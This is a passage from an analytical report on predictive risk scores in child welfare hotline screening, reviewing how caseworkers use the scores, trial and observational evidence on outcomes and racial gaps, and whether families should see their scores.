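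The researchers also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations. In their logistic regression, the odds of investigation fell by about 2 percent for each extra point (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This estimate is weaker evidence than the conversations. It is based on so few referrals that a rough 95 percent interval for a ten-point difference in score runs from 60 percent lower odds of investigation to 80 percent higher odds. The coefficient also doesn't measure the score's influence, because scores and decisions can be correlated even when nobody sees the scores. Allegheny County's screeners, for example, were already more likely to investigate high-risk cases before they had a tool. To isolate the effect of seeing a score, researchers have to compare teams with and without it, as the Douglas County trial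 did. According to Eiermann and colleagues, the trial found a slight increase in investigations of high-risk cases.

Workers knew the camera was on, and one remarked that the researchers were watching. But they did not know what the researchers wanted to learn, and they chatted freely about their personal lives. The timing of the recordings is a greater limitation, because they date from soon after the tool's introduction, and the county has since updated the model and moved its meetings online. Workers who have used a score for years may trust it more, or may have stopped looking at it.

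### When Allegheny's screens displayed the wrong score

Earlier research in Allegheny County made use of a fault that sometimes caused the tool to display the wrong score. From August 2016 to December 2017, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, though most displayed scores were still correct or close. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions on 11,802 referrals. If workers had followed the tool blindly, they would have responded to wrong scores in the same way as correct ones.

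The table shows how often staff investigated different groups of referrals. Referrals with the highest removal scores were labeled "mandatory", and staff could close them only with a supervisor's approval.

| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Before the tool, would have qualified for the "mandatory" label | 58% |
| After the tool, should have had the label | 71% |
| Displayed the label, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
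| Displayed the label wrongly | 57% |
| Displayed a score from 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed any other score from 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Workers investigated about 45 percent of referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, but their choices matched the recalculated scores more closely afterward. The tool therefore seems to have influenced which families they investigated. But workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, especially if it was too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the range.

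De-Arteaga and colleagues give a plausible reason why workers agreed more often with the corrected score than with the wrong one. Workers still had the caller's account and the original records, including the correct child welfare history, and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. But a screener who judged the family from its records and paid little attention to the score would have shown the same pattern without noticing a mistake.

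Investigations of referrals that should have had the "mandatory" label rose by 13 percentage points when the tool arrived. The displayed score doesn't easily explain this rise, because staff investigated about the same share of these referrals whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Perhaps the tool's introduction made screeners study families' histories more carefully, or perhaps something else changed at the same time. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool because they found no change in policy or in the types of calls.

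The recalculated scores sometimes used facts that changed after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. If an investigation supplied those facts, a referral's original score might appear too low partly because staff had investigated it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

Later decisions give some support to the workers' judgment. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Investigators did not see the scores, but they could consult much of the same history.

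### What the tool would have decided alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked whether Allegheny's workers had widened or narrowed the racial gap in the tool's recommendations. They compared the workers' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every referral that scored 15 or more and closing the rest. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points in the workers' decisions.

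In April 2022 the county gave the researchers data with more reliable identity numbers and a clearer marker for families who already had an open case. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The main result held, with a gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for the workers.

Another finding, about accuracy, did not hold in the new data. In the original data, the tool's decisions were correct more often than the workers' (51.0 against 46.5 percent), judged by later removals and repeat referrals. In the new data, the workers' decisions were correct more often (50.4 against 48.4 percent). Stapleton and colleagues now say that no clear conclusion about accuracy is possible.

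The tool was never meant to decide alone, so any figure for its "decisions" depends on an assumed cut-off. The county's only default at the time applied to cases labelled "mandatory". Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the screen labelled scores of 15 and above "high" risk, and because that cut-off would have led to about as many investigations as actually took place. Applying other cut-offs to the corrected data gives different gaps.

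| Who gets investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a score of 10 or more | 89.7% | 75.8% | 13.9 points |
| Everyone with a score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Only those with the "mandatory" label | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |
| Those whom workers actually chose | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The workers' gap is the smallest in every comparison, so the choice of 15 affects the size of the result but not its direction. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that 15 produced the second-largest gap of all the cut-offs from 10 upwards. The corrected data also undermine one of their reasons for choosing it, because a cut-off of 15 would have led to investigations of about 59 percent of the Black and white children, while workers investigated about 47 percent. A fairer test would use a higher cut-off that selects as many children as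 the workers did.

Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, call the comparison "purely theoretical" and prefer to compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced, which is a better way to judge whether it helped. The comparison with an imaginary policy is still useful to an agency that might one day automate some decisions to save money, a danger critics had raised. Both groups of researchers could be right, since workers may narrow the gap in the tool's recommendations and the tool may also narrow the gap in workers' decisions.

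Almost any disagreement with the tool would shrink the gap, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that workers corrected unfair scores. Suppose workers had followed the tool's recommendation in 40 percent of cases and tossed a coin in the rest. The coin tosses would produce no gap between the races, so the overall gap would be 40 percent of the tool's 17.9 points, or 7.2 points, which is almost exactly the gap in the real decisions.

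To learn how workers used the score, the researchers visited the hotline in July 2021 and observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. In one case, a friend had reported a single mother of four for drug use and neglect. The score was only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined drugs, young children, dental problems and an earlier truancy case. In another, the score was 20, but the screener wanted to close the referral because the child was already in custody. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a screener who thought that a ten-year-old prison sentence had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

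Such reasoning could easily reduce the racial gap, since Black families have longer histories with public agencies on average. Some screeners also said that they deliberately adjusted for biased reporting, while others said that they never looked at race. But the interviews took place three years after the decisions, and the researchers had shown workers the racial figures before asking about them, so the workers' explanations may be sincere but wrong. The study also does not establish that the smaller gap was fairer. Workers may have narrowed it partly by screening out Black children who were in danger.

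### Guessing how the model works

The same research group studied the daily work of Allegheny's screeners in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used contextual inquiry, which means observing people at work and asking them about it. According to Saxena and Guha's summary, screeners had received minimal information about how the tool worked, and its unexpected behavior made them consider it unreliable. The screeners made a game of trying to learn more about it together.

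Douglas County's teams played a similar game, guessing the score before they opened it. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, asked whether the family had much history, and decided to stick with 8. Guessing can teach workers roughly what raises a score, but they never find out whether their explanation for a surprising score was right.

Some of the workers' theories were out of date. Six of the screeners and three of the supervisors whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed believed that the tool scored families too high if they had more contact with public systems, or too low if they had less. One screener thought that being on welfare raised a family's score. By 2021 the model no longer used benefit records, though publicly funded treatment could still raise a score. The screener was therefore partly right about the pattern but wrong about the cause, and a worker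 who corrects for an input the model doesn't use introduces a new error.

In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Lingwei Cheng found that the decisions of less experienced screeners matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had screened calls before the tool existed. The less experienced screeners may be sensibly using good information because they have less knowledge of their own, or they may be deferring to the score. In either case, the reassuring results from the period of wrong scores are less relevant today, because they came from a workforce that had learned the job without a score. As those workers leave, an agency can lose the skill that let them go against a bad recommendation.

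### Timing, approval and training

An agency can change how workers use a score without altering the model, for example by changing when they see it. In Douglas County, the team saw the score after its first discussion, which protected its independent judgment but also gave members a position to defend. Showing the score first would probably increase its influence, including when it is wrong.

Allegheny's procedure combines the two. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the county's human services department, screeners generate the score once the referral has complete information on the people, risk, safety and allegations. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners making a recommendation before running the tool. The supervisor, who makes the final decision, then receives the report with the score attached. An examiner who watches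 only the screeners might therefore conclude that the score comes too late to matter much, even though the supervisor sees it from the start.

Approval rules probably have a stronger effect than timing. A screener in Allegheny needs a supervisor's approval to close a referral with the high-risk label, but not to investigate one with the low-risk label. This makes investigation the easier choice in both cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool mainly increased investigations among the highest-scoring referrals, most of which had the high-risk label. In Douglas County, where the score came with no default decision, it seldom changed a team's decision. The counties differ in other ways, so the approval rule may not explain the whole contrast. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that a score with a default decision will work the same way as a score without one.

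An examiner should also ask the agency how often supervisors override the label, which cases it excluded from that rate, and whether it counted families or children. The rate means little without those details. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that staff closed 34 percent of referrals that displayed the "mandatory" label. Using recalculated scores and the original data, Cheng and colleagues reported that supervisors had screened out 21 percent of *children* with that label. In the corrected data, workers investigated fewer children overall, so the true share screened out was probably higher.

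The third choice concerns training. Douglas County gave its staff three hours of it, during which they learned that the score used past records, ignored the current report and didn't require any particular action. Some still said they hadn't read the materials or didn't understand the scores. A more useful session might give workers a few old referrals and ask them to work out what a score of 12 means as a percentage, which records it used, and which facts from the call it couldn't take into account. Workers also need feedback. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that, before the tool, Allegheny's screeners rarely learned what had happened to a family after their recommendation. Without that information, screeners can't learn whether they tend to be right when they disagree with a score.

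Showing workers the reasons for each score can mislead them. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high stakes decision makers* describes Sibyl, a set of interfaces that explain scores to call screeners. Its explanations compare each child with the average in a database of abuse and neglect cases. Three earlier referrals might lower a child's score because the average child in the database has more. A screener who sees this may conclude that the model is broken when it is working correctly. The order of the factors on the screen could also affect the screener's decision.

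### Signs of trouble

One added step in the software can provide much of what an examiner needs. The worker records a provisional decision before seeing the score, and the system saves it with the score and the final decision. The examiner can then set aside the cases where the provisional decision matched the score and look at what happened in the rest.

If workers almost never change a provisional decision after seeing the score, or open the score only after making the final decision, they may be consulting it only because the rules require it. Disregarding the score is sometimes right, as when a caller's account of a fresh injury outweighs a low score based on old records. But if workers find a reason to dismiss every score that conflicts with their judgment, the agency is paying for a tool it doesn't use, and it shouldn't tell the public that the tool guides its decisions.

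If nearly all the decisions that workers change move towards investigation, that suggests workers are protecting themselves. A worker who closes a referral with a score of 19 leaves a record that will look terrible if the child is later hurt. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a referral "because of the score". Both decisions that changed there moved towards investigation, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and both changes may have been right. The examiner can check what investigators found in the cases where workers changed their decisions, and ask supervisors whether they have ever criticized anyone for following a low score.

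Finally, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared overrides by group. They cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which increased the racial gap in detention after the risk tool was introduced. They found no such pattern in Allegheny. After Allegheny introduced its tool, investigations of referrals that qualified for the "mandatory" label rose for both races, slightly more for white children, and did not vary with neighborhood poverty.

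An examiner should run this check separately for high and low scores, because a combined rate can hide opposite errors. For example, staff might override 20 percent of recommendations for both Black and white families, but mostly to cancel recommended investigations of white families and to start investigations of Black families that the tool advised against. To test whether different kinds of calls explain the pattern, the examiner can compare families with the same score and similar allegations. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score can also counter a stereotype by prompting workers to compare a Black child with other low-scoring children instead of with their assumptions about Black families. If so, the examiner should see workers drop provisional investigations of low-scoring Black children once the score appears.

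## Estimating what the tool changes for children and families

Even an accurate model whose scores workers read carefully may not make any child safer. Suppose a model flags 100 children, all of whom are in danger. Screeners would have investigated 90 of them anyway, so the flags lead to only ten more investigations. If an investigation protects one endangered child in five, the tool protects two children.

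To measure the benefit, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened to the same families if workers had not seen the scores. The most reliable method is a randomized trial, which divides families by chance into those whose scores workers can see and those whose scores they can't. If the trial is large enough, the two groups are alike on average in every other respect, including things nobody recorded, so a later difference too large to be chance is an effect of the scores. Evaluators usually keep every family in its assigned group, even if workers never opened its score. Leaving those families out could bias the result, because workers may skip the score in the clearest cases.

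Without a trial, an evaluator can use a difference-in-differences comparison. This takes the change over time in a group the tool could affect, A, and subtracts the change in a group it could not, B:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

If investigations fall from 50 to 44 percent of referrals in a county with a tool, and from 50 to 48 percent in one without, the estimated effect is a fall of 4 percentage points. This is correct only if both counties would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Nobody can observe that, so evaluators check whether the two counties followed similar trends before the tool was introduced.

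### A Colorado trial with hospital records

The strongest evidence that a score can make children safer comes from one of Colorado's largest counties. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomized 4,681 children there by household. Screening teams could see scores for one group but not the other. Families stayed in their assigned group if someone reported them again, which happened to 42 percent of the children during the trial. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where they could see one. They could disregard it, and no score triggered a default decision.

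The researchers linked these children to statewide hospital records and counted visits starting 30 days after the first referral. The table shows the results for the 3,431 children whose first referral came in the trial's first year. The 95 percent intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | 95% interval |
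|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 21.0 | −6.0 | −10.7 to −1.3 |
| High priority, such as emergencies | 66.0 | −10 | −21 to +1 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 16.8 | −2.0 | −6.3 to +2.3 |
| Assault or self-harm | 2.0 | −0.7 | −1.6 to +0.2 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 to +0.7 |

Injury visits fell by 29 percent, though the interval runs from 6 to 51 percent. The other four estimates also point to less harm, but each could be due to chance. Diagnosed maltreatment, the outcome closest to the agency's purpose, was too rare to estimate the effect usefully. Visits for cancer and COVID did not change, which makes it less likely that injury visits fell because families had started to avoid hospitals.

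Grimon and Mills also combined the five outcomes into a harm index, which fell by 0.061 standard deviations. By comparison, the index was 0.34 standard deviations higher for children whom the agency removed during the trial than for the other children in the group without scores. The clearest change was among the most severely affected children. The share in the worst 1 percent of the index fell from 1.6 percent to about 0.5 percent, or roughly 20 fewer children.

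Grimon and Mills later decided to limit the hospital analysis to the first year's referrals and to combine the outcomes into an index, neither of which was in the plan they registered before the trial. They disclose both changes and give a sensible reason for the first. The county made the scores available for all families when the trial ended, so children who joined late had only a few months of usable hospital records. But when all the children are included, the fall in the index shrinks to 0.049 standard deviations and is no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The result is also not significant when the index records only whether each kind of visit happened, not how often.

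The random assignment had faults too. The developers' research center, which ran it, accidentally overwrote the group assignments of 238 children, and Grimon and Mills had to exclude them. The attempted repair moved another 80 children from the group without scores to the group with them. It also made large families without a recorded mother more likely to have a score. Three siblings in such a family had a one-in-eight chance of going without a score instead of one in two. Grimon and Mills adjusted for the number of siblings, which should correct for this. For the children who switched groups, they calculated how much the result could change under extreme assumptions. In the least favorable case, the harm index still fell by 0.047 standard deviations, but this too could be due to chance.

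These weaknesses make the size of the benefit uncertain, but they don't provide a convincing alternative explanation for the benefit itself. A second trial that measured the same outcomes, specified in advance, would settle much more than further analysis of this one.

### How injuries could fall without more investigations

The county investigated about 30 percent of referrals with or without the scores. Workers who saw the scores were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children, so they can't have reduced injuries by following the model's ranking.

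Grimon and Mills argue that the score summarized a family's history, so workers could pay more attention to everything else. Teams' notes mentioned siblings or custody in about 63 percent of cases with the score and 59 percent without it. The notes also contained more words that separate old events from new ones when teams had the score. Investigators, who normally did not see the score, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited after a team had used it, compared with 6 percent when the team had not. Nearly all the reduction in harm occurred in complicated referrals, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

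This explanation could account for the whole benefit only if investigations prevented all of the expected harm that better selection moved into the investigated group, and slightly more. Children whom teams screened out had a harm index 0.074 standard deviations lower when the score was available. They made up about 69 percent of the sample, so better selection moved about 0.051 standard deviations of average expected harm (0.69 × 0.074) into the investigated group, but average harm fell by 0.061. The 0.074 and 0.061 estimates are both imprecise, so a smaller and more plausible benefit also fits the data.

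The trial gives little support for making investigation the default at high scores in that county. When teams did not have the score, the children with a 20 whom they screened out later suffered unusually high levels of harm. Teams that had the score seemed to recognize more of those in danger. Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating every child with a 20 would have increased investigations by a fifth, with only modest further gains.

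They also estimate that the tool would easily pay for itself. It cost about 250,000 dollars to develop and costs 15,000 a year to maintain, and they value the benefit at 5 million dollars. They count each of the 20 fewer children in the worst 1 percent as a prevented case of maltreatment, so the benefit is much less certain than the costs.

### Low-scoring Black children in the Colorado trial

In the Colorado trial, investigations of Black children with below-median scores fell sharply when teams had the score, although critics of these tools expect them to increase investigations of Black families. Without the score, teams investigated about 69 percent of these children, compared with 27 percent of other low-scoring children. With the score, they investigated about 32 and 30 percent, respectively.

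The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only about 170 children (3.6 percent) were recorded as Black, and the county did not know the race of another 29 percent. Dividing the Black children by score and trial group left 23 in the smallest of the four groups, so a single decision could change that group's rate by more than 4 percentage points. The estimated reduction in the racial gap was 40 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 5 to 75.

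Grimon and Mills's preregistered analysis used the full scale from 1 to 20 instead of dividing children at the median. It also pointed to a smaller gap, but chance could explain both that result and the estimated 13-point fall in investigations of Black children at all scores. Harm among low-scoring Black children did not visibly rise, but there were too few of them to rule out an increase.

In the trial, the gaps in harm between Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children and their peers shrank by an estimated 53 to 84 percent. None of the four reductions was statistically significant by itself, with p-values from 0.15 to 0.55. Grimon and Mills rely on a joint test, which gives a p-value below 0.001. If the four estimates were independent, their combined p-value would be about 0.2, so the joint result depends heavily on how they are correlated. Someone with access to the data should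 check the joint test.

### Trials in Northampton and Douglas counties

A newer trial, in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, tested a risk score later in the process, when supervisors of investigations decide which cases need closer scrutiny. The trial gave supervisors the score alongside the standard case records. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later maltreatment referrals. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

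These results differ from Colorado's, where access to the score had no clear effect on removals or repeat referrals. In Northampton, decisions changed mainly for the highest-scoring children, as the tool's designers presumably intended. But the outcomes were all measured within the child-welfare system, and a fall in referrals is weaker evidence that children are safer than a fall in injuries.

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran the trial in Douglas County, Colorado, which is also the source of the transcripts of screening meetings. They randomized teams by day instead of randomizing families. This design works well for testing whether a score changes a team's decision, and the trial found that scores slightly increased investigations of high-risk cases. The design is less suited to measuring what happens to children over the following year, because if a family's first team had no score,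 the team handling the next call about that family might have one. The two groups would gradually become more alike, which could hide a benefit or a harm.

### Morning and afternoon sessions

Technical faults can sometimes substitute for a trial. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the case management system could display scores in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. After the tool arrived in December 2021, morning teams investigated 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was 11 in both sessions. Simply comparing these rates would mislead, because the mix of callers and allegations also differed between sessions.

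Data from before the tool arrived could have shown whether morning teams had always investigated more. The paper's abstract describes a difference-in-differences design that would make this comparison, but the paper's discussion of limitations says the design was impossible because unreliable timestamps prevented the researchers from telling morning from afternoon sessions in the earlier period. The results therefore depend on statistical adjustments for the supervisor, the date and the type of referral.

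With those adjustments, teams using the tool investigated low- and medium-risk referrals about 9 percentage points less often, and very-high-risk ones about as often as before. Haim and Vaithianathan describe the effects as modest and say they faded, even though teams consulted the score more over time. The effects may have faded because workers had already learned what the score could teach them, or because they had become used to checking it without changing their decisions.

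Other results in the paper are weaker than its summary suggests. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the tool moved lower-risk cases from formal investigation to the less intrusive family assessment. But in their most complete model, children in the lowest of the five risk categories were 6 points more likely to get a formal investigation and 8 points less likely to get a family assessment. They also associate the tool with a 3-point fall in repeat referrals within 720 days. The referral data end 624 days after the tool was introduced, so families referred after its introduction had less time to be reported again. Over 75 days, a short enough period for a fairer comparison, there was no clear difference.

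The display itself may have influenced decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan compared children whose predicted risks fell just below and just above the boundaries between color categories. Teams investigated more children and used the formal track more often just above the boundary between orange and red than just below it, although the county had never said that red should mean "investigate". Most of the other boundaries had no visible effect.

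### Allegheny's racial gaps before and after the tool

Allegheny County is a better place than the Colorado trial county to study racial disparities because about half of its referrals involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues analyzed 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019 that staff were free to screen out. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 10.9 percentage points before the tool was introduced and 3.3 points smaller afterward. Most of the change came from a drop of about 4 points in the rate for Black children, while the rate for white children barely changed.

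The gap narrowed most among referrals with scores from 18 to 20, where it fell by 6 points from a starting level of about 9. The default is to investigate most of these referrals, which probably left screeners less room to treat similar families differently. The 29 screeners who handled at least 20 calls in both periods also became more alike, and fewer of them showed very large racial gaps. The reduction lasted only among the highest-scoring referrals. Across all referrals, the gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then partly returned.

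A before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from anything else that narrowed the gap in 2016. For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues used a comparison group of abuse referrals that state law requires to be investigated whatever their score. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of referrals followed by a removal within three months after the tool was introduced. The figures come from their simplest model and cover 2015 to 2019.

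| | Black children | White children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals the tool could affect | −1.4 | +0.5 | −1.9 |
| Referrals always investigated | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

Subtracting the second difference from the first, before rounding, gives an estimated effect of −1.6 points. With controls for the type of referral, it is −1.7 points, or about half of the original racial gap in removals. The result narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5 percent level. The comparison group consists mainly of reports of physical and sexual abuse, while the other referrals mostly concern neglect, so the two groups might have followed different trends without the tool. The data on abuse referrals start only in 2015, which leaves little time to check this.

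Among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment, staff still investigated Black children more often, but the gap fell from roughly 9 to 10 points to between 6.2 and 7.2.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) summarizes an earlier evaluation that the county commissioned from two outside researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince. They had only 17 months of data from after the tool's introduction, too little to detect small effects. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the evaluation's results suggested that the tool had made decisions to investigate more accurate, particularly for white children.

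### Confirmed maltreatment in 121 counties

Eiermann matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted predictive tools for open investigations. Overall, confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1 percent. It fell among Black and Hispanic children, rose among high-risk and low-income children, and showed no clear change among white children.

The way these tools work may explain the rise. The most widely used one estimates the chance of another confirmed case within 12 months and flags children above 50 percent. A flag commonly leads the caseworker to review the file in depth and a supervisor to examine it separately. Two people examining a family more closely may find maltreatment that one would have missed. They may also be reluctant to close a case that the software has flagged. Eiermann's data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

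The tools did not reduce later confirmed maltreatment, which is a serious disappointment because preventing it was one of their stated purposes. Children could still have been safer, since agencies that look more closely at families may confirm a larger share of the maltreatment that remains. The effects also varied between counties. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research on one state where tools for open investigations increased intervention in poorer families in some counties and reduced disparities in others.

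### Why the results differ

The table compares the six evaluations. The developers' part matters because they have a professional, and sometimes a financial, interest in the outcome.

| Place and method | Stage of decision | Outcome | Effect | Developers' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Colorado county, trial | Hotline screening | Hospital visits for injuries | Down 29% | Supplied scores and ran the random assignment, but were not authors |
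| Northampton County, trial | Investigation | Placements, services and later referrals | Placements and services up at highest risk, later referrals down | The abstract mentions none |
| Douglas County, trial | Hotline screening | Decisions to investigate | Slight rise for high-risk cases | Built the model, but were not authors |
| Western county, morning and afternoon sessions | Hotline screening | Decisions to investigate | About 9 points lower at low and medium risk, then fading | One of the two authors develops such models |
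| Allegheny County, before and after | Hotline screening | Racial gaps in investigations and removals | Down 3.3 and 1.7 points | Two of the three authors built the tool |
| 121 counties, before and after | Investigation | Confirmed maltreatment | Down about 1% overall, up for low-income and high-risk children | No developer among the authors |

Some of the variation comes from when workers see the score. At the hotline, a score can only affect whether someone investigates or offers help. Investigators then gather new facts, usually without seeing the score, before anyone decides whether to remove a child. A supervisor who sees a high score during an investigation can arrange services or press for a placement directly, so the score is likely to have a larger effect on placements.

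Default decisions may also affect whether a racial gap narrows more among high-scoring or low-scoring families. In Allegheny, which has a default for high scores, the gap narrowed most among high-scoring families. In the Colorado trial county, which had no default, it narrowed among low-scoring families, perhaps because teams felt more confident closing a referral when the score was low.

A tool's effect also depends on how well the agency made decisions before and what help it can offer. If screeners already treat similar families alike, a score can't do much to reduce disparities. Choosing the right families will prevent little harm if the agency has little useful help to give them.

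Only the Colorado trial measured children's health outside the agency. The other studies mainly show how decisions and agency records changed, which doesn't establish that children were safer. Haim and Vaithianathan, for instance, count a closer match between scores and decisions as an improvement, but it is one only if following the score leads to better decisions.

The developers' involvement doesn't explain the whole pattern. Vaithianathan, whose group built several of the models, also co-wrote the western county study, which reported small and fading effects. She and Putnam-Hornstein built the Allegheny tool, still work with the county and have interests in a data consulting company, as they disclose in their study with Rittenhouse. These ties could influence choices that readers rarely see, such as which years to include or which measure of error to emphasize. Registering the plan in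 advance is a good protection because readers can then spot later changes, as they can in the Colorado trial. Letting outsiders repeat the analysis also helps, and researchers can ask Allegheny County for access to its data.

### When more removals are good or bad news

A rise in removals does not by itself show whether the tool helped or harmed children. The extra removals in Northampton may have protected children if supervisors used the score to find those in serious danger whom they would otherwise have missed. But if the score made supervisors more suspicious of families who could have managed with help, the removals separated children from their parents needlessly.

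The fall in later referrals seems to favor the first account, but placing more children outside the home would by itself cause some of that fall. Suppose half of the highest-risk children would be reported again if they stayed at home, and the score leads to 40 extra placements from this group. Neighbors and teachers then have little reason to report those parents, so about 20 referrals disappear even if no child is better off. To learn whether the placements helped, an evaluator would have to compare the children's injuries, health and schooling with those of similar children who stayed at home.

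A rise in removals can also make the model look more accurate than it is, because most of these models predict removal. If workers become more willing to remove children with high scores, more of the predictions come true. In the western county, 0.36 percent of children were removed within 75 days when the team had used the tool, compared with 0.13 percent when it had not. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest the difference may reflect better targeting of the most serious cases. But the percentages represent about 16 and 10 children, and teams may have consulted the score more often when they were already worried.

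Evaluators also use removals to count mistakes. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a referral as a missed case if staff screened it out and a child was removed within six months. After the tool was introduced, missed cases fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of referrals involving white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of those involving Black children. These declines are encouraging, but a general drop in removals would also lower the rates, and the researchers had no comparison group that could rule this out.

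Rittenhouse and colleagues count an investigation as unnecessary if no removal follows within six months. By this measure, unnecessary investigations became less common overall but more common among the highest-scoring families. They argue that these families may still have benefited, since early help can prevent a removal. Research on children just above the cut-off for default investigation supports this argument only in part, because these children had fewer injuries but their parents went to jail more often. If an investigation counts as justified when a removal follows, and possibly as helpful when none does, almost no result could count against the tool. Evaluators should therefore decide which results would count as harm before they see the data.

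A fall in removals needs the same scrutiny. In Allegheny, the racial gap narrowed mainly because fewer referrals involving Black children ended in removal. Those children may have avoided a needless separation, or some may have stayed in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues did not track the children's health, but researchers have previously linked the county's referrals to hospital records and could do so again to check whether injuries rose among Black children after the county introduced the tool.

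## Telling families about a score and letting them challenge it

Evaluations measure a tool's average effect on families. But if a wrong record raised one family's score, that family needs a way to find out and someone who will act on the mistake.

In the invented model, a baseline of −4, two earlier referrals and a sibling's removal gave the seven-year-old a 14 percent probability of removal. If the county's software had confused two women with the same name, and the sibling's removal belonged to the other family, the correct *z* would be −3 and the probability about 5 percent. Nobody at the agency would have any reason to look for this error, but the boy's mother would notice it at once if someone showed her the record.

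| What she would need | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a score exists | She can't challenge something she has never heard of | If the agency closes the call, a notice could alert an abusive adult that someone reported the family |
| The inputs and their weights | She can spot another person's record or an outdated one | Some records may concern an ex-partner's treatment |
| Correction of errors | Otherwise the same error will raise the next score | The mistake may sit in a jail's or clinic's database, which the agency doesn't control |
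| Access for her lawyer | A lawyer can ask how staff used the score | A judge may give the number more weight than it deserves |
| A decision-maker free to disregard the score | A corrected score is useless if nobody will reconsider the decision | A review takes time, and the child may be in danger |

Agencies disagree about whether to share scores with families. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that Allegheny County kept scores from families and their lawyers. Erin Dalton, then the department's director, feared that parents who knew their scores might stop seeking services. Bruce Noel, who oversaw the screeners, was torn about sharing scores because the tool is complicated. Oregon also withheld its scores. In Colorado, Douglas County said it would share scores on request, and Larimer County planned to share them if it adopted the tool it was testing. Thad Paul, a Larimer manager, called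 it "unethical not to share the score with families".

Dalton's concern is reasonable, since Fong found that investigations already leave mothers wary of clinics and schools. But it is a better reason not to use treatment records than to hide that they are used. A parent who would avoid treatment because it raises a score has an interest in knowing that it does. The model's complexity is a weaker reason for hiding this, because Allegheny's developers chose a model whose weights staff can read. Parents also can't easily manipulate a score based mostly on their past.

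The danger of alerting an abuser arises mainly when the agency closes a call without investigating. If it investigates, a caseworker visits the family, and federal law requires the worker to tell the parent what the allegations are. The agency could disclose the score then, with other people's medical details removed. It could also give the full record to the parent's lawyer under a confidentiality order and bar its own staff from citing the score in court. This would address the objection Allegheny County raised when it resisted a judge's demand for a family's score, saying it didn't want the number to influence the case.

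### New York City's severe-harm model

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used a risk model since May 2018 without giving families any of these things. Its former commissioner, Gladys Carrión, had opposed predictive analytics. *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk* (Abdurahman, 2021) reports that when a White House official asked her about it in 2016, she said "It scares the hell out of me". Carrión resigned later that year, after the killing of a boy whose family the agency knew, and her successor began a review of the whole agency.

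The agency's own analysts built the model, with help from academic consultants. It ranks open investigations so that a quality assurance team can choose which ones to check, because the team can review only 200 or 300 a month. It doesn't screen hotline calls.

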